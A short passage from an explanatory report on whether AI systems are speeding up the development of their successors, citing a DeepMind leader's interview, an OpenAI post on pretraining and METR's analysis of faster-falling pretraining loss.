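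A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the same laboratory, was more optimistic. He called AI that helps to build its successors a major factor in recent gains, in an interview described by The News International in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). The two statements may be compatible, since an important contribution isn't the same as a measured speed-up, but the second included no comparable figure.

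OpenAI wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. The post also included the company's record of pretraining loss. METR, an independent evaluator, used that record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) to calculate that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Better algorithms, better data and more compute could all contribute to such a fall, whether people or agents made the decisions. These figures don't measure what share of learning rates, architectures or data mixtures agents now choose.
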